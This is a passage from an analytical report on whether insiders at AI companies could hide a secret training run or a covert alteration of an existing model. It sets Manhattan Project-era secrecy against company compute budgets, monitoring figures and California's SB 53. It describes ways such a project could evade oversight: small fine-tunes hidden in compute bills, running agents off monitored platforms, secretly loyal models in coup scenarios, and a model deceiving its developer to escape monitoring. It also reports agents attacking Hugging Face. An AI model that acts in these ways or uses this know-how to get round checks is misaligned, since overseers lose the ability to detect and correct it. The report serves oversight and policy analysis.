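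A secret can succeed even if it is later exposed, as Hagen also notes, following the philosopher David Coady. It only has to last until its owners have what they wanted. The Army needed about three years to build the bomb, and British ministers told Parliament about Chevaline after most of a decade's work. A model that counts every eventually exposed secret as a failure will overstate how well exposure protects overseers.

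### Estimates for hidden AI projects

Researchers who study covert AI projects have mostly counted chips and electricity rather than people. They usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip.

The most explicit figures come from *Plan A*, a scenario AI Futures Project published in July 2026, in which the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI development. A reader's comment on the group's follow-up post quotes the central estimate. China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation", if it started diverting chips a year before the agreement and both sides were competent. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

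This is an estimate of how much could be hidden, not of the chance that a given project would be found. A reply to the comment adds that the 1.5 million is "before accounting for detection". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the scenario, explains the reasoning. Most chips sit in data centres too large to hide easily, and inspectors could trace most of the rest through manufacturers' customer records. The planners assume that 1.5 per cent would escape, slightly more than the top of the quoted range, and that a project of that size would need over a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That delay depends on another rough estimate, that a tenfold cut in compute slows progress about sixfold (80 per cent interval 3.5 to 8). AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

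*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses production figures to limit how large a hidden cluster built from untraced chips could be. Of 20.2 million chips produced, 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the remaining 4.5 million could probably be traced too, leaving at most around a million for a hidden cluster. The paper considers a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to conceal but cannot rule out a secret one. It gives no overall probability, because that would depend on what intelligence agencies can do when they combine their methods.

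Electricity use is another clue to a hidden AI project, though it is becoming less useful. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. The computing that chips deliver per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continues, the same computing would need only about 32 megawatts after three years, making the project harder to pick out among the roughly 500 data centres that already use more than 10 megawatts.

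Human sources can reveal a covert project whether its sites are large or small. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could work even if a government split its project among many small clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 ways to check compliance, including several for finding covert projects, but ranks them by informal judgement rather than measured detection rates.

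All of this work concerns international agreements, in which one state hides a project from another. The calculations apply poorly to a team hiding a training run from its colleagues, because the team could use chips its employer bought openly, in a known building with an existing electricity supply. Inspectors could trace every chip in the world to its owner and still miss the run, since tracing ownership doesn't show what the chips are doing.

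*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post, considers AI companies that automate their research in secret. One objection it lists is that the risk of a leak grows with the number of employees who know and the importance of what they know. Grimes's model accounts for the number of people, N, but keeps p, each person's chance of leaking, the same however much is at stake. If the post is right, p should be higher for a momentous AI project than for a routine one, though neither the post nor Grimes estimates p for an AI company's staff.

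## AI company records and outside estimates: how large a training project is inside its company

A secret training run needs people who keep quiet, as well as chips and money that others in the company want. Outsiders know more about the chips and money than about the people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published a prospectus in October 2026 before a planned public share sale. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has postponed its own sale, so its figures come from leaks, investor presentations and outside estimates.

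### What the companies spend

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $18.8 billion from January to September 2026, more than half of its operating expenses, according to the amended prospectus as reported in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives $8.95 billion for the first six months, which leaves about $9.9 billion for the third quarter.

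OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI.

| Company and period | Compute, $ billion | Share for training, research and internal use | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 6.8 | 60% | Estimated from press reports |
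| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | 8.95 | At least 66% | Total self-reported, share estimated |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | 9.9 | Unknown | Subtraction from self-reported totals |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 17 | About half | Estimated from reported figures |
| OpenAI, 2026 | About 50 | Unknown | A commitment, not final spending |

Even the companies that pay these bills have trouble predicting them. OpenAI's forecast of its 2026 cash burn, the amount by which cash going out exceeds cash coming in, rose from $8 billion in early 2025 to $17 billion later that year and $25 billion in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) then reported a forecast of $45 billion, citing unnamed people familiar with the finances. An auditor who looked for a secret project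 by comparing OpenAI's cash burn with its forecast from the start of the year would have a $20 billion gap to explain, and ordinary growth could account for all of it.

Anthropic had a similar surprise on a smaller scale. It spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The prospectus says such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year deals (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

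### Final runs, experiments and customers

An AI company uses its chips to serve customers, run experiments, and carry out the final training runs that produce the models it releases. Of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $0.64 billion. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude, which the prospectus does not break down.

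*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) provides the best evidence on how research spending divides. It covers OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research computing costs when they sold shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu estimated how many operations each released model's training took, converted these into chip-hours and multiplied by a rental price. They then compared each company's total with its spending on research computing over roughly the same period.

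Final training runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on developing models in 2024, 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. All three percentages have wide margins of error, but even if they were doubled, final runs would account for less than half of this spending.

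This pattern makes it hard to find a secret model by the kind of subtraction Harrison used on the Pentagon's budget. Subtracting the final runs of OpenAI's released models from its 2024 research computing leaves about $4.5 billion, presumably for ordinary research. A secret final run would be part of that remainder, because Denain and Wu counted only publicly known models.

Outsiders also can't learn much about the size of a training run from yearly changes in a company's research spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute on the final training run for GPT-5 than on the one for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's research computing budget was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI was probably running more experiments.

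### Chips and the largest sites

Outsiders can count chips only roughly. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind about 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. The 90 per cent range for Anthropic runs from 842,000 to 1,717,000. The width of that range is almost nine times the size of a secret project with 100,000 chips, so nobody could detect such a project from the estimate.

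OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over time in units of electrical power. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The last amount is enough to power roughly 1.5 million average American homes.

Single sites have grown just as quickly. In September 2024 the largest AI data centre in the world was Colossus 1, which belonged to Elon Musk's group of companies and had the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled about every seven months since. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first in November 2026 at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

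These are also estimates, which Epoch AI bases on satellite images, building permits and its knowledge of how such sites are built. An analyst can measure a building's cooling equipment this way, but the same building can be used for experiments, training and serving customers, and it looks the same from above whatever the use.

### One training run, worked through

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100s. An H100 can perform at most about 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second on the kind of arithmetic most training uses. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume 40 per cent utilisation, meaning they average 40 per cent of that speed.

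Each chip then performs about 3.96 × 10^14 operations a second, so 100,000 chips perform 3.96 × 10^19. At that speed, a run of 5 × 10^26 operations takes 12.6 million seconds, or 146 days, and uses 351 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $702 million.

The estimated cost depends on the assumed price and utilisation. Denain and Wu allow for prices between $1.50 and $3, which would put the cost between $0.5 billion and $1.1 billion. They also assume a utilisation of only 15 to 35 per cent, mainly because they were modelling the H800, a version of the chip with slower memory and connections. At 25 per cent, the run would take 234 days and cost $1.1 billion. By comparison, OpenAI spent about half a billion dollars on the final runs for all the models it released from spring 2024 to spring 2025.

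None of this includes experiments. If a secret team had to repeat the trial and error that took nine-tenths of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, its project could cost $7 billion. But Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the leaders can skip much of the exploration by learning from the leaders' results. A secret team inside a company would be even better placed to do this, because it could read its colleagues' results.

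Anthropic's compute bill for 2026 will come to about $28.7 billion if the fourth quarter matches the third. The example run would take 2.4 per cent of that bill, or 1.4 per cent of OpenAI's $50 billion bill. Both shares are larger than the Manhattan Project's share of American war spending, which was 0.66 per cent.

The run would make up an even larger share of the spending category it belongs to. If it had taken place in the first half of 2026, it would have used up to 12 per cent of the $5.93 billion that Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use. That is close to the secret factory's share of the construction line in the 100-unit budget. As in that example, growth would help to hide the project, because Anthropic's compute bill rose by about $4.3 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, six times the cost of the run.

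The chips would be harder to overlook than the money. The run would occupy 8 per cent of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025 for almost five months. The company says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand from customers than it can serve. Teams that are short of chips have good reason to ask who is using 100,000 of them. They should have less reason to ask as the company grows, because the same run would take up a smaller share of its chips.

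### How many people it takes

The number of people who work on one major model is unknown. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That figure includes sales, legal and administrative staff, so it is only an upper limit on the number of employees who could be working on a single model. Even that limit is about 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's peak contractor workforce.

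One reason for the difference is that other companies do most of the building. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic plans dedicated data centres of its own under the name Anthropic Direct, but even there outside partners will find the land and power and manage the sites, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Construction workers made Oak Ridge conspicuous, and New Carlisle has them too, but the company openly announces the capacity they are building, whatever it later trains there.

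Two other figures suggest that a small group could attract less notice than the headcount implies. Anthropic's staff grew by about 170 per cent in a year, so more than three in five employees had been there for less than twelve months. New colleagues are less likely to know which large jobs are normal. Anthropic also says Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September. If so, a few people could produce code that once needed a larger team, although counting contributions reveals little about how much human judgement went into them.

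The team size of 200 used earlier to estimate the risk of a leak is therefore an assumption, which these records neither support nor contradict.

### Altering a model that already exists

Insiders who want a dangerous model may not need to train one from scratch, because their company's best model already has most of the abilities they would want. They could train it further to remove its refusals to help with crimes, for example, or to change whose instructions it follows. This can take far less computing power than the original training run.

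Companies seem to do something similar for ordinary commercial reasons. Denain and Wu left out models that the three companies had sold to customers without releasing them publicly. They thought this mattered little, partly because those models probably came from "a small amount of additional training" on the same base as the public ones.

How small the amount would be depends on the change, and there is no general figure. The table below assumes 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent of the example run's operations, at the same utilisation and price.

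| Operations | Chips | Days | Cost | Share of Anthropic's 2026 compute bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 (full run) | 100,000 | 146 | $702 million | 2.4% |
| 5 × 10^24 (1 per cent) | 10,000 | 15 | $7 million | 0.02% |
| 5 × 10^23 (0.1 per cent) | 1,000 | 15 | $0.7 million | 0.002% |

The smaller runs could cost more than this if they use reinforcement learning, a common training method in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Chips work less efficiently here because the model has to write out all its attempts first. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 per cent utilisation in one place and 1 to 10 per cent in another. At 10 per cent, the middle run would take about two months and cost $28 million, which is still only 0.1 per cent of the bill.

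A secret project of that size would not be a megaproject. The Manhattan Project ran into trouble with Congress because its costs outgrew the budget headings that hid them, but an alteration costing a few million dollars would probably never become too large to hide that way. A spending limit, or an alert when one team takes thousands of chips, could catch a secret full training run but miss the alteration.

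### What companies can see of their own computing

Anthropic has built its own software to assign work to chips from several suppliers and four chip families. The company describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". The software has to track where it sends each job, so the company probably has good information on how busy its chips are and which accounts are using them. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers, and outsiders don't know who inside the company reviews the records.

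Chip-use records would also have the weakness of the wartime audits. A manager can confirm from them that a research team used 1,000 chips for two weeks, but has to look at the work itself to check the team's description of it.

Suppliers can see some of this as well. Anthropic's prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its compute needs, a concern for the company because all three also compete with it. They would be well placed to notice a sudden jump in demand, but they have much less reason to ask about a job that stays within the capacity Anthropic has already paid for.

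A company can take days to find out what its own systems have done. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI reported in August that it had established on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI had started the agents itself as part of a test, so the computing was no secret inside the company. But for a week after the attack ended, OpenAI did not know what that computing had done. This delay comes from a single case that OpenAI reported itself, and nobody has published a typical figure. Insiders hiding a project could also mislead the people checking, which did not happen in the July case. Colleagues would have about twenty times as long as that week to notice a full training run, but only about twice as long to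 notice a two-week alteration, which would have no outside victim to raise the alarm.

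## Which lessons from the state cases carry over to AI companies

An AI company could not have hidden the Manhattan Project, because it cannot seize land for a factory or send an employee to prison for talking, and no Office of Censorship would ask editors not to write about it. But a company that wanted to build a model in secret would not need a site like Oak Ridge or have to ask Congress for the money.

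### Keeping people quiet

The wartime press code was voluntary, and editors held stories back because they wanted to help win the war. The Army's advantage over a company was mainly that cooperation, rather than legal power. William Colby could no longer count on it in 1975, when he asked newspapers to hold stories about the *Glomar Explorer*. A company that asked a newspaper to drop a story about a secret model would have a weaker claim than he did.

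A state can use criminal law to keep its staff from talking, while a company has to rely on contracts. Confidentiality agreements are so common in technology firms that asking someone to sign one raises no suspicion, and breaking one can be expensive. In May 2024 Vox reported that former OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, and OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms. A threat like that might silence someone who is unsure how serious a matter is, but it would probably do less to stop someone who thinks the public is in danger.

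AI researchers already criticise their industry in public. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, about 1,337 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development.

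Neither act revealed a secret project. Signing a statement with a thousand others, including founders and chief scientists, is much less risky than exposing an employer alone. Still, the signatures suggest that many staff have strong views about the dangers of their work, which supports the idea that a momentous AI project is more likely to leak than a routine one.

Staff turnover is also a bigger threat to secrecy for a company than it was for the Army. Many workers left Hanford and Oak Ridge, but few of them knew what they had been building. An AI researcher who leaves a secret training project will usually know its purpose and may join a rival.

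An AI company could compartmentalise its work to limit what each person knows. But its teams share a stock of chips and would notice a shortage, whereas the Army had separate sites for separate tasks.

### A smaller budget to hide in

The $702 million training run calculated earlier would be a larger share of Anthropic's or OpenAI's compute spending than the Manhattan Project was of American war spending. By this measure, a company has less room in its budget to hide a large new model than the wartime government had to hide the bomb.

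The comparison reverses if insiders alter a model that already exists. An alteration costing about $7 million would go unnoticed in either company's bill. The Army could not have made an atomic bomb by spending a few million dollars to adapt an ordinary bomb.

Companies also have to deal with outsiders who keep their own records. Manhattan District officers reviewed contractors' stock filings for clues to the project, and the CIA chose a cover company with a single owner. An AI company that rents chips from Amazon or Google cannot edit its supplier's invoices or logs. Once it sells shares to the public, an outside auditor must check its accounts.

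These records would probably help an inquiry into the project more than they would help anyone notice it. An investigator with a date and a site could compare the company's account of a job with the supplier's, but an investor reading a prospectus sees only a total for research computing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, model size, dataset size or training time of several of their most resource-intensive systems.

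### Nobody outside has to approve it

The Army told congressional leaders about the bomb in 1944 because it needed more money, and it bargained with Albert Engel in 1945 for much the same reason. A company doesn't need a legislature to approve its research budget. Its directors may approve an annual total, but no general rule requires them to vote on each training run. Investors will want to know about sales and costs, and they can refuse to provide more capital, but a company that already has enough computing for its ordinary work can use some of it for a secret project. The CIA was in a similar position in 1954, when it could start the U-2 with money from a reserve and tell four lawmakers more than a year later.

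Concealment also depends on how many leaders share control. The CIA's director could not release the U-2 money on his own, and several senior officials argued unsuccessfully against Project Azorian. At a company, the chief executive alone might authorise a training run, choose who knows about it and decide what to tell the board.

A board can fail to hear about an important model even when nobody takes elaborate measures to conceal it. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board when the company released ChatGPT in November 2022, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board was not told in advance and learned of the release on Twitter. Toner had voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, so her account is one side of a bitter dispute. It also doesn't show that anyone meant to hide ChatGPT, which OpenAI may have considered a minor release at the time.

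A company could also lose track of its computing power without any plot, as the National Reconnaissance Office lost track of its programmes' reserves. Research teams that fear a chip shortage have a reason to hold on to spare chips. Managers who don't know how many spare chips the teams hold would find it hard to tell when an insider had used some for another purpose.

### Unreleased models need no cover story

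The CIA invented a seabed mining business to explain the *Glomar Explorer*, but an AI company can explain its chips, electricity use and guarded buildings by truthfully saying that it trains AI models. It can even admit that it has a powerful unreleased model, because every developer has one at some point. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, and an employee who heard about an unreleased model during those seven months would have had no reason to think it odd.

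The longer a company uses a model before release, the less outsiders learn from tests on released products. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made this point in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). A model can cause harm while only its developer is using it, so a test just before release may come too late, or never happen if the company never releases the model. Testing before release suits a product such as a car, whose main danger is to the person who buys it.

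The 2026 paper *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that companies report what the models they use internally can do, how they use them, what safeguards they have and who is in charge. Reports on use would come closest to revealing a hidden project, because capability tests cover only the models that somebody has submitted. But the company would write the reports itself, so insiders could keep a model out by hiding it from the people who compile them, and nobody else would have to lie.

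### When AI agents do the work

Everyone a secret project needs might object or talk. AI agents could reduce the number of people needed, and Anthropic published figures in September 2026 that give some idea of how far this has gone. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company released the figures with other measurements meant to convey the pace of AI development.

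Anthropic measured Claude's role in its AI research and development on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works without humans. At AL3, the AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

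The figures come from a prototype index that Anthropic built from Slack messages and other records of its own work. A person still supervised the tasks Claude led, so the figures do not mean that it replaced 26 per cent of the research staff. They also do not imply a matching gain in speed. In its August 2026 risk report, summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

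The evidence was even weaker in February, when Anthropic argued that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) noted that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because the model already scored near the top of most of the company's tests.

AI can reduce the number of people a project needs even if it cannot do everything. If agents let 20 people do work that once needed 200, the chance of exposure within a year falls from 4.7 per cent to 0.5 per cent, using Grimes's formula and the higher of the two earlier leak rates. The reduction in staff could be larger in one of Anthropic's scenarios, described in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or 100,000.

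But Anthropic also found that human code review had become a bottleneck. An honest company would have to slow down or hire more reviewers, whereas insiders with a secret could skip the review. That would remove witnesses, but nobody would have checked their model for faults.

Agents leave detailed records, which is a disadvantage for anyone keeping secrets. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, nearly six for every employee. Automated monitoring checked all their actions beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the more than a billion decisions made that month. A separate system reviewed agents' past actions and picked out about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks. About 50 of those transcripts reached a human each week.

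People at the company read only one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. They could not read them all, and closely examining 50 serious cases a week may be sensible. But for a hidden project, it matters more who decides what the monitor looks for. A system built to catch agents that disobey instructions may not flag agents that faithfully carry out an executive's improper instructions. The published figures also cover only one platform, and insiders might run their agents elsewhere.

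Anthropic sorted at least some of its computing from a sample week in July by purpose, and found that about 6 per cent of the computing used for AI research and development went to safety work. This suggests that a company could sort all its large computing jobs every week and ask for an explanation of any that didn't fit. The check would be much stronger if the people sorting the jobs did not report to the people running them.

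### What secret internal use might lead to

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a few people could use advanced AI to seize power over a state. AXRP interviewed Tom Davidson, who works at the research institute Forethought, about the paper in episode *46* (2025). Its argument is that an ordinary coup needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who might refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, a leader who controlled the systems would no longer need their consent.

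The paper describes several ways of gaining that control. A head of government or a military commander might openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI project might train a model to be secretly loyal to them, so that it behaves normally in tests but later acts on their behalf, perhaps after an army has installed it in military equipment. Or a small group might keep the best models to itself and use them for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until it is strong enough to take over.

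These routes would leave different evidence inside a company. A secret loyalty might require only a small amount of extra training, which is easy to hide in a compute bill. Exclusive access might require no secret training. The company could train a model openly, tell its staff that the model was not ready for release, and let a few executives use it with its safeguards off. Training records would look normal, and the problem could show up only in records of who had used the model and for what. Davidson and his colleagues recommend auditing models for secret loyalties, adopting rules against misuse that bind a company's own leaders, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems.

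Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) covers internal use more broadly. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, worries that a company could lose control of a model that helps build its successors, and that a company could gain great power without outsiders noticing. A company that wanted to do ten times as much research used to have to hire people, which competitors and journalists could see. If AI systems do the extra work, the company could become much more capable while its headcount barely changed. Apollo Research proposes that companies extend their safety policies to unreleased models, set rules on who may use them, and share some information with governments.

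Both papers describe possible futures, so neither can be tested against a real case. The strongest objection to the idea of exclusive access is that it gives little advantage unless the hidden model is well ahead of everyone else's. Several companies now sell models of roughly similar ability, and making research less than twice as fast would not quickly open a large gap between them. Davidson and his colleagues can answer that automated research might widen a lead much faster later. The evidence so far neither confirms this nor rules it out.

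Apollo Research's argument about missing signs also needs some qualification. A company might double its research output without hiring anyone, but it would probably need more computing power. Outsiders could see some of the new data centres, though not what the machines inside were doing. Headcount is becoming a less reliable guide to what a company can do, but its electricity use still roughly indicates how much computing power it has.

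In the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one participant argued that people who attempted an AI-enabled coup would make it much easier for the AI to take over, because they would have to trust it with power and would have few humans left to supervise it. This gives even selfish insiders a reason for caution. If they replace the staff who might report them, they also lose the people most likely to notice that the model is not loyal. The risk is less likely to deter someone who badly overestimates his own control.

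Another objection to the proposed disclosures is that reports on a company's best internal models could help rivals copy them or help thieves decide what to steal. The House Intelligence Committee raised a similar concern about spy satellites in 1983. As with the satellites, this risk is a better reason to restrict who reads the reports than to have no reports at all. California's legislators chose a confidential system of this kind.

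### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53*, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as the first of several state bills on potentially catastrophic AI risks to become law. The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

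The example training run, at 5 × 10^26 operations, is five times the threshold. An altered version of that model would also be covered, even if the alteration took only a thousandth of the computing, because the law includes the original run's operations in the count. So the small projects that a spending check would miss still fall within the legal definition, although that doesn't settle what the company has to report about them.

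A developer must publish a report when it makes a new or substantially modified model available to a third party, but not while the model stays inside the company. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover extensive internal use, models that get around oversight, and protecting unreleased models from unauthorised changes by insiders.

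Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of *any* assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. If insiders hide a model from the company's risk staff, there may be no assessment and so nothing to summarise. The company might be breaking its own framework, which the law forbids, but state officials could not tell from the summaries.

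The law's rules on reporting incidents have a similar gap. They do not list an executive deceiving the company's directors about a model as a critical safety incident in itself. Unauthorised modification of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count before anyone is hurt, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

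The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrower than the dangers described in the coup paper, and it might not include taking power without violence. It covers only a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through weapons assistance, certain crimes the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a loss of control.

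Few people will see the internal-use summaries, because the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff who need to know and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report on incidents, with names removed and cases combined. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025) shows that amendments removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosures and contractors from its whistleblower protections.

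Whistleblowers probably matter more than the summaries for exposing a project that its leaders have hidden. Under the California Legislature's final text, a developer may not use a contract to stop certain employees from telling the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. It also may not punish them for doing so. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, but must withhold a report from any officer or director it accuses.

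This suits cases where the same executive authorises and oversees a project. But the special protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The person who sees an unexplained job on 1,000 chips may be an engineer who schedules computing, or a technician at Amazon's data centre. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report breaches of law, so the engineer would have some protection, though perhaps not for reporting a danger that broke no rule. Rumours about the Manhattan Project came largely from contractors' workers, whom the amendments left out.

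The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The prospect of publicity may be a stronger deterrent than the penalty for a company that has just spent $702 million on a training run.

The European Union's AI Act requires earlier notice. Under Article 52, a provider must tell the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. This kind of rule could reveal a large model before training ends. It is less clear how far the duty covers models that nobody outside the company will ever use. A group of insiders can also break a reporting rule as easily as any other rule.

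Anthropic has also promised to place outside evaluators inside the company with access comparable to its own employees', according to Ghaffary. They should see more than the five congressmen did on their two-day guided tour of Oak Ridge. But an ordinary employee would not know about a secret project, so the evaluators would need access to complete records of computing and model use, and the right to ask about anything they could not identify.

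### If the company works for a government

A private company keeps secrets mostly through contracts and habit, but a government customer could add state powers. If officials classified a project, employees who revealed it could face prison instead of a lawsuit. Staff would need security clearances, and the company could legally refuse to explain the work to uncleared directors. The A-12 case suggests that a later lawsuit might not reveal the facts either, since the government could claim the evidence was too secret for a court to examine.

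Investors could lose some protection as well. Companies with publicly traded shares must normally keep accurate books and maintain controls over their spending. Under the Securities Exchange Act, the head of a federal agency responsible for national security can issue a specific written directive excusing a company from those duties for an act done in cooperation with the agency. A directive lasts a year unless the agency renews it, and the agency must send the congressional intelligence committees an annual summary. The Northrop affair, in which an ordinary sales report almost revealed a secret bomber, showed why such powers are useful to the government.

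SB 53 would help less here. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and AGORA's text of SB 53 allows companies to redact published documents to protect national security.

Government involvement would bring in new overseers, too. If the Pentagon made the work a special access programme, it would have to notify the defence committees before starting. Any Pentagon money for the work would have to come from an appropriation. The work would be easier to hide from the public, but a few lawmakers and inspectors would gain a right to information they don't have about purely private projects.

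Financial oversight of a secret AI project would depend heavily on who paid for it. In Project Azorian, the government supplied the money and Howard Hughes lent his name as cover. An AI company could reverse this by paying for a model itself while an agency provided the secrecy, though nothing suggests that any has done so. Under such an arrangement, oversight would be weak on both sides, because the appropriations committees would have no request to examine and investors would see only a total for research.

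The openly announced US programmes are much smaller. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, less than a third of the cost of the example training run. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to build a shared AI platform for scientific research at its national laboratories, under the name Genesis Mission. Some of those laboratories began as Manhattan Project sites, but the President announced this project at the start. It is impossible to tell from public programmes whether a classified one also exists, as the years of official silence about spy satellites showed.

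### State and company compared

The strength of evidence in the last column refers to the comparison, not to the history of the state case alone.

| Feature | State case | AI company | Effect on concealment in a company | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | Editors cooperated during the war | No similar claim on reporters | Harder | Strong |
| Staff | Criminal penalties, and most workers did not know the purpose | Contracts, and staff who can join rivals | Harder | Moderate: much open criticism, but no measured leak rate |
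| Budget, new model | Bomb was 0.66% of war spending | About 2.4% of Anthropic's 2026 compute bill | Harder | Moderate: depends on an assumed price |
| Budget, altered model | No equivalent | About 0.02% of the same bill, or less | Easier | Weak: the size of the alteration is assumed |
| Outside records | Army checked contractors' stock filings | Suppliers and auditors keep records that insiders cannot edit | Harder, mainly once someone is looking | Moderate |
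| Approval of money | Army had to return to Congress in 1944 and 1945 | No legislature votes, and directors may see only totals | Easier | Strong on the rules, weak on what boards see |
| Buildings | Oak Ridge and Hanford were new and conspicuous | Data centres already exist and have an ordinary use | Easier | Strong |
| Cover | *Glomar Explorer* needed a false mining business | Unreleased models are normal | Easier | Strong |
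| Control at the top | President, budget office and a few lawmakers | One executive may authorise and oversee | Easier | Weak: one former director's account |
| Labour | 125,310 contractors' workers at the peak | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research, under human supervision | Easier, if the trend continues | Weak: one company's own figures |
| Duty to report | Pentagon must notify committees of special access programmes | California receives summaries of any internal-use assessments | Easier | Strong on the wording, weak on how it works in practice |
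| Government backing | CIA supplied money and secrecy to a private owner | An agency could classify a company's project | Easier from the public, harder from some officials | Weak: no confirmed AI case |
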